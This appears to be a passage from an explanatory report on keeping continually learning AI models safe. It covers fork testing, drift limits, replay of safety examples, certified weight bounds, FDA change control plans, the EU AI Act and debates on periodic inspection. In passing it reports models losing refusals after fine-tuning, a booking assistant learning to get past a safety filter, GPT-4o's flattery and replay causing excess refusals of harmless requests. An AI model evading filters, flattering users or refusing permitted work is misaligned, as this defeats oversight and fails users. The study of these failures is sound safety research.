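Computers could generate even the largest of these numbers of answers. If an answer has 500 tokens and a million tokens cost $10 (both invented figures), testing one version costs $150. Testing the monthly checkpoints would then cost $900, and testing the forks would cost $27 million, or about $27,000 per firm. That is less than the roughly $35,000 each firm would pay to keep its own trillion-weight fork running. People could not check all the answers, because reading those from a single version would take 500 hours at one minute each.

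The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, the test requests resemble real ones, the grading software catches every fault, and the weights stay fixed during the test. It also covers only one fault. OpenAI's tests of its flattering GPT-4o update would have missed the flattery however many answers they covered, because none of them measured it. Many forks would receive fewer than 30,000 requests a day, so testers would have to reuse old requests or invent new ones.

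A 95% confidence level is also weak when so many versions are tested. If each of the 182,000 versions had a fault rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, about 9,100 of them would pass by luck. To be 95% sure that none did, the developer would need about 150,000 clean answers per version instead of about 30,000.

Developers can run fewer tests if they know which requests to test. If the fault occurs only in answers to requests about malware, and these make up 1% of all requests, an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 means 1 in 100 among malware requests. About 300 malware requests answered without the fault are then enough. This works only for faults that someone has thought of.

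Testing all the forks together saves less work than it seems to, because it can miss a single bad fork. A developer could draw 30 answers from each of 1,000 forks and show that the average fault rate is low. But if one fork failed in 1% of its answers, a hundred times the limit, all 30 of its answers would still be clean about three times in four.

A developer could also test the learning process instead of each version. It might run many copies through months of simulated work and train another model to forecast how a given set of experiences will change the assistant's behaviour. But the forecasts will fail if small differences in experience can grow into large differences in behaviour, and a few simulated runs can't rule out such sensitivity.

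### Limits on drift

The Oxford group suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the tested version, and testing it again whenever it differs too much. The developer would then not have to retest forks that have hardly changed.

The drift penalty in Bach and colleagues' table, which uses a standard measure of how far two models' word probabilities differ, made almost no difference to safety. A strict limit on drift might do better than a penalty, but an average can easily hide a change in rare cases. If 1 in 1,000 requests calls for a refusal, a model that has stopped refusing may still answer the other 999 exactly as before. A rule that requires a new test only when more than 1% of answers change would miss this. The developer could measure drift on harmful requests only, but that would amount to another safety test.

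How far the weights have moved is no better a guide to whether a model is still safe. Bach and colleagues picture a safe model's weights as lying in a basin, a region within which the refusals hold. Safety collapses abruptly at the edge, so a small change to the weights there can matter more than a large one in the middle. Elastic weight consolidation, which limits this movement, helped Qwen2.5 but hardly helped LLaMA. In Alssum and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with this method fulfilled 44.8% of harmful requests after maths training. After programming training it fulfilled 8.7%, but it solved only 8.5% of the test tasks, compared with 20.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

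Choosing the training examples worked better than limiting drift. Bach and colleagues calculated the size of each example's gradient, which indicates how strongly the example would change the weights. They discarded the examples with the largest and smallest gradients and trained on the rest. In a smaller experiment with 3,000 examples from one dataset, Qwen2.5 fulfilled 18.4% of harmful requests after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after training on a random selection, and 5.8% after training on those with moderate gradients.

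The strongest pulls typically came from questions with very short answers, where the model would normally have written several sentences. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with these examples. The selection also required 51% more computing. LLaMA still fulfilled 18.3% of harmful requests, nearly six times its original rate. Some of LLaMA's improvement may reflect less training, since random selection also reduced the figure.

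### Replaying safety examples

The replay method in Alssum and colleagues' table gave much stronger protection. Before fine-tuning, the developer stores a few hundred harmful requests and the scores the safe model gives each possible next token of its refusals. During fine-tuning, the software adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the old and new scores. If the safe model gave the first word of a refusal a score of 5, and maths training has lowered it to 2, the penalty is (5 − 2)² = 9, and the next training step pushes the score back up.

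For the maths training, 250 stored examples were enough, and the model's maths score fell slightly, from 24.8% to 22.0%. The method also worked when Alssum and colleagues deliberately replaced 30% of the maths problems with harmful requests and answers. The model then fulfilled 4.8% of harmful requests, compared with 84.8% without replay. When a tenth of the data was harmful, it fulfilled 3.5% with only 50 stored examples.

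Replay also made the model refuse too often. When a tenth of the data was harmful, it refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 1.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. Many of CodeBot's legitimate users work in security and would often have such requests refused. Another method, which keeps the model's internal representations of the new material close to the old ones, refused only 3.0% of these requests and needed no stored examples. But it failed suddenly when the harmful share of the data rose from 10% to 20%, with the model fulfilling 55.6% of harmful requests.

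A file of 250 examples is small enough to ship with every copy of a model, so replay would suit in-place learning better than most remedies. Alssum and colleagues tried it with only one round of fine-tuning. Over thousands of updates, a model might keep refusing requests like the stored ones but stop refusing others it used to refuse.

### Separate parts, logs and reversible updates

The Oxford group also proposes separating the parts of a model that hold safe behaviour from the parts that learn. Alssum and colleagues and Bach and colleagues trained adapters, which seem to provide this separation because the main weights stay frozen, but their models still lost many refusals. The frozen weights may still contain everything needed for a refusal, but the adapter changes how the whole network responds.

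A filter outside the model is better separated from further training, because it can stay frozen and block harmful answers however the model changes. The developer must keep the filter's verdicts out of the training data, or the model may learn to get past it. Even a filter that only removes bad examples from the training data can teach the model to do this, as happened with Williams and colleagues' booking assistant.

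Logs of what a model learned would help after an accident. Without them, investigators may be unable to tell whether the original training, later learning or both caused the harm. With the original checkpoint and every training example in order, engineers could repeat the learning with suspicious examples left out. They would also need regular backups of the model, because training on GPUs is not exactly repeatable. The logs would contain users' conversations, which creates a privacy problem. They are also a poor early warning, since training on harmless-looking maths problems can do as much damage as training on obviously bad data.

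Software can also withhold an update until a monitor has approved the answer it is based on, so that the model never learns from rejected answers. For stronger protection, the developer can train a hidden copy and put it into use only after it passes a test. This applies a release test to a single fork, so the developer again has to test every version.

An update is harder to reverse once others have followed it. Suppose a model has a single weight of 0.5 and a bad lesson raises it to 0.9. A good lesson then moves it halfway to 1.5, which gives 1.2. Subtracting the 0.4 added by the bad lesson leaves 0.8, but the good lesson alone would have moved the weight from 0.5 to 1.0. The size of the second change depended on the first, so fully removing the bad lesson's effect means returning to the checkpoint before it and repeating the good lesson.

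Researchers may eventually be able to check a model's internal features instead of its answers. If they knew, for example, the 50 features that produce refusals, software could check that these still worked after every batch of updates and might detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. According to the Oxford group, mature methods for tracking such features through learning do not yet exist.

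### Certified bounds on updates

All these remedies leave open whether the next update will be safe. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to settle this in advance:

1. The developer sets a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task.
2. The software searches for a range for each weight, as wide as possible, such that every combination of weights within the ranges meets the requirement.
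3. If a later update pushes a weight outside its range, the software moves it back to the nearest permitted value.

For example, a model with two weights might calculate (first weight × 1) + (second weight × 2) and have to give a result above 1.5. If the first weight can vary from 0.9 to 1.1 and the second from 0.4 to 0.6, the result lies between 1.7 and 2.3, so every permitted combination passes. If training tries to raise the first weight to 1.4, the software sets it to 1.1.

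The guarantee holds whatever data produced the update, even if an attacker supplied it. One certificate could cover all 182,000 versions in the example of the 1,000 forks, and the amount of testing would no longer grow with each update. Such a certificate could also suit regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, whose guidelines allow planned updates that a manufacturer can show beforehand to be safe.

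The method is far from ready for a chatbot. The range of possible results widens with each layer of a network, and the calculation increasingly overstates it. In a chain of ten layers that each multiply a signal by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, the signal could end up anywhere from 0.35 to 2.6 times its original strength. To keep a guarantee in a deep network, the software may have to freeze the early layers almost completely, which limits how much the model can learn.

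Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it on small networks that recognized handwritten digits and on the last layer of a larger network that sorted photographs. In their language tests, frozen language models turned each text into a list of numbers, and only a single layer could change. That layer used the numbers to detect hate speech or to label the text positive, neutral or negative, and none of the certified models wrote text.

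The certificate also depends on the test data. The examples must be independent random draws from the situations in which the model will be used, and testing a finite number of them leaves a margin of error. For a fault rate, one of the paper's formulas gives a margin of √(ln(1/β) ÷ 2N), where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 30,000 clean examples and a β of 5%, the margin is 0.7%, far above 1 in 10,000. Reducing the margin to 1 in 10,000 with this formula would take about 150 million examples. A formula designed for rare faults would need far fewer, but the requirement would still have to define the fault precisely enough for a computer to measure it.

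### Whether a frozen model is safer

Behdin and colleagues reject the assumption behind these remedies, that the tested version is the safe one. They argue that as the world changes, a fixed model either becomes unsafe or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks. A system that keeps learning might also adapt to new safety rules without a developer having to train a new model from scratch.

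Test results depend on the requests as well as on the weights. Thirty thousand clean answers to January's requests are little evidence of how CodeBot will handle a library released in March. If someone finds a security hole in a popular component, a CodeBot with frozen weights may keep recommending that component until CodeBot's next release, while one that learns in use could stop after a few corrections.

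A rough calculation shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose the world produces one new fault of this kind each month. With monthly releases, a frozen model has the fault for 15 days on average. A model that updates daily loses it after one day, but each of its 30 updates has a chance q of introducing a new fault, which lasts d days before someone notices and removes it. The learning model has fewer faulty days if

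1 + 30 × q × d < 15

If monitoring finds new faults within two days, learning is better as long as fewer than 23% of updates introduce one. If faults take a month to find, the limit drops to about 1.6%. Fast learning is therefore safer only if faults are found quickly, and rare or subtle faults take the longest to find. The calculation also treats all faults as equally serious, although a system that stops refusing harmful requests could do more harm than one that gives an outdated recommendation.

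Behdin and colleagues have not measured this trade-off. Their pendulum simulation shows a loss of performance, not the kind of safety failure that Alssum and colleagues measured. To test a learner during development, they suggest that engineers deliberately distort the rewards or the incoming data and watch how the system adapts. They also limit their argument to systems whose feedback people can trust.

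Feedback on refusals often fails that condition. A user who wants malware is dissatisfied when CodeBot refuses and satisfied when it complies, and the person whose computer the malware later infects never rates the answer. Continued learning should correct a broken recommendation quickly, because the programmer notices that the code doesn't work, but it could weaken refusals just as quickly.

Developers can also correct a frozen model between releases by changing its standing instructions, adding a filter or, like Cursor, releasing a new shared checkpoint within hours. In-place learning has its clearest safety advantage when a change affects only one copy, such as a worn joint in a single robot.

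## How US medical-device rules and the EU AI Act treat products that keep learning

A company that sells a medical device in the United States usually has to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety. Software that improved every month could need 12 applications a year. To avoid this, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what result each must reach. If the FDA authorizes the plan together with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

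### What a change control plan contains

The FDA proposed such plans for AI in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for the same three elements as the FDA's edition of December 2024, which describes them in detail:

- **Description of modifications.** This lists a limited number of specific changes and the performance the device should have after each.
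- **Modification protocol.** This sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will receive the update and hear about it.
- **Impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The guidance is only a recommendation, but a manufacturer must follow its own authorized plan. A device that departs from the plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

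The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Comparison with the original catches slow decline that Composer's release gate could miss. The maker must also keep the test data away from the people and software doing the retraining.

A plan covers only the changes it lists, even when an unlisted change improves the device. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care monitor with a plan to reduce false alarms. After retraining, the maker finds that the model can also predict a patient's crisis before it begins. The maker needs a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

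### Automatic and local changes

The plan must state whether each update is manual or automatic. A manual update needs a person to act or decide at some point, while an automatic update, which the FDA also calls continuous learning, does not. An automatic update can still have a release gate, since software can run the test and install only the versions that pass. In the 2024 edition, the FDA accepts both kinds in principle but is more cautious about automatic updates. It advises makers to limit how far such updates can go and to consult the agency before applying.

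The plan must also state whether a change is global or local. A global change goes to every device on the market, so the devices remain interchangeable. A local change differs between hospitals or even patients, and the plan must explain which local conditions justify it. The labelling should then describe the version at each site.

The FDA illustrates local changes with software that recommends ventilator settings. The maker retrains the model for patients with a certain disorder, checks its recommendations against patients' outcomes and installs the new version only at the sites concerned. This needs no new application. In a variant of the example, the maker has to judge which answers are correct by a standard other than the one in its protocol, and even this small departure requires a new application.

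### One image reader at three hospitals

Suppose a program reads chest X-rays and flags feeding tubes that are in the wrong place. The original version finds 90% of misplaced tubes. The maker's plan lets the program retrain every three months on each hospital's own X-rays, and a new version may go into use only if the maker can be 95% confident that it finds at least 85% of misplaced tubes at that hospital. If the new version finds a share s of the n misplaced tubes in the hospital's test set, an approximate lower limit is

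lower limit = s − 1.645 × √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

These are invented results for three hospitals:

| Hospital | Misplaced tubes in the test | Tubes found | Share found | Lower limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 372 | 93% | 90.9% | Pass |
| B | 400 | 332 | 83% | 79.9% | Fail |
| C | 50 | 45 | 90% | 83.0% | Fail |

Hospital A gets its new version. At hospital B, the maker records the failure and leaves the previous version in place. If the plan treats each hospital's update as a separate change, the failure at B doesn't delay the update at A.

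The maker may repeat the test if an investigation shows that it failed for a reason unrelated to the plan, such as mislabelled X-rays. But the maker can't lower the threshold to 80% for hospital B and install the new version. That would depart from the plan and probably require a new application.

Hospital C fails because it has too little evidence. Its new version found the same share of misplaced tubes as the original device, but 50 cases are too few to rule out a true share below 85%. If the version found 90%, the hospital would need about 98 misplaced tubes in its test set to rule that out. If one X-ray in 50 shows a misplaced tube, it would have to collect and label about 4,900 X-rays. Small hospitals would therefore often have to stay on the shared version, even where a local one might serve their patients better.

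A new version can also fail its test and still be safer than the old one. If hospital B uses an unusual X-ray machine, the old version might find only 80% of misplaced tubes there. The new version would then be an improvement, but the plan would keep it out of use. The maker should still learn of the problem, because the FDA expects makers to monitor how their devices perform after release.

The example leaves out false alarms, so a program could pass by flagging every X-ray. A real plan would need a second threshold to limit them. The FDA says test data should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data, but a version made for one hospital has to be shown to work on that hospital's patients. If the maker uses the same test set every three months, it may gradually tune the program to those X-rays. In the 2024 edition, the FDA asks makers how they would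 prevent this.

### How common the plans are

The FDA's guidance gives no total for devices with an authorized predetermined change control plan. The agency recommends that each device's public summary describe its plan, so counting them requires checking the devices one by one. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) describes worldwide adoption of such plans as growing rapidly. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators has issued its own guidance to bring national rules closer together.

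It is even less clear whether any authorized device learns in place. The 2024 edition says that the FDA "will consider" plans for automatic updates, and it mentions the agency's experience in reviewing them. But it names no device that has such a plan, and all of its examples are hypothetical. A legal route therefore exists for a hospital program that retrains itself, but the guidance doesn't show that any maker has used it.

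### The EU AI Act on systems that continue to learn

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or evaluates whether people can repay a loan. Before selling one, its maker must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. A substantial modification later requires a new assessment.

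Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the maker determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will keep meeting the Act's requirements as it changes. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the first assessment foresaw, so it seems that planned central retraining would not count as one either.

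The EU rule resembles the FDA's plan, but the check is weaker. The FDA reviews each plan before the device goes on sale. Under the EU Act, the makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment software, assess their own systems. A maker could describe its future changes loosely, and the system might start learning before any outsider had read the description. Article 43(4) also sets no minimum standard that a change must meet.

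Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose a recruitment program receives applications from 100 people in each of two equally able groups. It selects 60 people from the first group and 40 from the second for interviews, and the employer hires a quarter of the interviewees from each group, or 15 and 10 people. If the program then learns from the list of new employees, 60% of whom came from the first group, its original preference is reinforced, even though interviewees from both groups were hired at the same rate.

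Makers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The recruitment program could learn from hiring rates instead of totals, or test its predictions by inviting some applicants at random. GPT-4o's flattery came from a related loop, but the Act does not automatically classify a general chatbot as high-risk.

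Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Both were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

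### Later changes to general-purpose models

The general-purpose models behind ChatGPT and Claude come under a separate part of the Act, which has applied since August 2025. That part has no equivalent of Article 43(4), because a developer doesn't need a conformity assessment to release a general-purpose model. The developer must keep the model's technical documentation up to date. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, and these duties continue after release.

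The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat any further training by the developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that retrained its model daily would therefore not be creating a new model, with its own paperwork, each day. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training.

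That threshold is very high for learning on the job. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, an insurer training its own fork would take on a model provider's duties only after using more than 10²⁵. In Alssum and colleagues' experiment, training on maths problems undid much of a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the computation that had gone into the model, so the amount of computation is a poor sign of whether a fork has become less safe. Even below the threshold, the insurer would have duties under the high-risk rules if it used the fork for a purpose such as pricing life insurance.

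### Planning for lessons nobody can list

A change control plan works for the X-ray program because the program has one task, and experts can agree on the correct answer. A general-purpose assistant has no single intended use. CodeBot's developer could foresee that it will need to learn about new software libraries, and could write a test for that, but could not list everything it will learn from millions of conversations. Under a strict reading of the FDA's rules, every unforeseen useful skill could need a new application, like the monitor's ability to predict a crisis.

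A plan could instead specify what must stay the same. The developer would leave open what the model learns but require every new version to refuse requests for malware, for example, and to write secure code at least as often as the original. Such a rule would have caught the damage from the maths problems, which nobody would have put on a list of dangerous lessons. The plan could also limit the learning process, such as which data the model may learn from and how often it may update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' certified ranges for weights are a technical version of the same idea.

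Advance planning can work this way, but it protects only against faults that someone has named. A plan based on OpenAI's list of checks in April 2025 would have allowed the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o. For a general-purpose model, a plan can set a minimum standard, but developers also need monitoring to find the faults that nobody predicted.

The FDA has begun to consider devices built on such models. In a discussion paper released in August, the FDA (2026) suggests a "competency assessment", loosely inspired by the way medical schools and hospitals train and evaluate doctors. A device would first take benchmark tests and then show in clinical use that it works as intended. This approach examines general ability instead of listing individual changes, which suits a model with many uses. However, doctors are licensed on the assumption that learning something new won't make them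 suddenly forget basic medicine, but it can make a neural network do so.

The maker of a device may not control all of its changes. If a hospital chatbot runs on another company's model, that company can update the model without consulting the hospital or the chatbot's maker. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that monitoring may therefore also have to cover the underlying model. The FDA's discussion paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, and the agency took comments on it until 19 October 2026.

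### Patel's case for periodic inspections

In his later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel doubts that regulators should focus on the moment before release. He argues that many proposals for AI regulation assume a developer trains a model, checks it and then deploys it, but that if the main model changes every day, no special moment separates training from deployment. He thinks monthly or quarterly risk inspections would make more sense, if governments want safety evaluations at all. He also argues against fixing any system of regulation now, because nobody knows what the technology will look like even a year from now, and an outdated law could be counterproductive.

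His argument about timing is sound for later updates, since test results go out of date as a model learns. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that every evaluation state how long it remains valid. It also proposes continuous certification, in which regulators would watch a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once.

But inspections alone would leave long gaps. Even if inspectors never miss anything, a fault that appears at a random time lasts an average of 45 days before the next quarterly inspection, or 15 days before the next monthly one. A quarterly inspection on a random day would have had roughly a 1 in 18 chance of falling within the about five days that the flattering version of GPT-4o was in use.

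The release of a new model is also still a distinct event, even if the model later changes every day. Millions of people may gain access that day to abilities no earlier model had, and a check at the end of the quarter would come too late to prevent some harms, such as a large cyberattack. Patel's essay gives another reason to keep the early check, though he doesn't use it that way. He points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February but released it to the public only in June. If models learned mainly from deployment, a developer that delayed release like this would lose four months of experience, and a competitor with a worse model could catch up by releasing sooner. Developers would then have a stronger motive to cut their own testing short.

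Regulators can use both approaches. The FDA's plan combines approval before release, a test for each change and monitoring afterwards. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to evaluate their riskiest models before release and, in most cases, to update their report on the most capable ones at least every six months. This is a periodic review, though less frequent than Patel suggests.

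The history of both systems partly supports Patel's warning against acting too early. The FDA took more than five years to go from its first proposal to final guidance, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules before they took effect. But both also wrote provisions for products that keep learning, even though they didn't know exactly how those products would work. The US law left the details to guidance, which the FDA revised within nine months. A law that requires developers to control changes, and leaves the methods to guidance, is less likely to become outdated than one that prescribes a particular test.

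### When users change the model

Patel mostly has one shared model in mind. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, a Lawfare article, Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) considers what happens if each user's model changes separately. He argues that there would be at least as many models as users, which "could be the nail in the coffin" of rules that apply to particular models. The EU Act and California's SB 53 both use the amount of training computation to decide which models to regulate. That amount is a less reliable guide to risk if a model can acquire dangerous abilities later, for example in a university laboratory.

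Rules aimed at companies instead of models have a similar weakness, because they cover how a developer behaves while building a model but may miss what happens to the model afterwards.

He illustrates the liability problem with the example of an insurance agent. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model, and a software company then adapts the model for the insurance industry. Over time, the agent who uses it unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but may not know how to detect or prevent it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls what the model learns. The software company comes between the two and knows the particular risks of insurance.

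The loss of control may be smaller than this example suggests. A model learns from the agent only through software that turns the agent's reactions into training steps. If the developer or the software company runs that software on its own servers, it can filter the data, test each fork and restore an earlier version. It would then be reasonable to hold that company responsible for changes an ordinary user couldn't foresee, and the user for deliberate misuse. Wilf-Townsend himself says much depends on whether companies keep hosting the models or people run them on their own computers. In the second case, a developer may be unable to check or recall a fork.

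He discusses possible responses including continuous monitoring, examination of individual users' versions and rules on how developers let their models change. Monitoring every version could reveal a great deal about the person who trained it, since the inspector might have to read that person's conversations. Limits on the learning process need less surveillance, because a regulator can examine the update software once for all users. Advance planning under the FDA's rules and Article 43(4) is already a form of such limits, and they would be most useful for forks on private computers, where nobody can inspect each new version.
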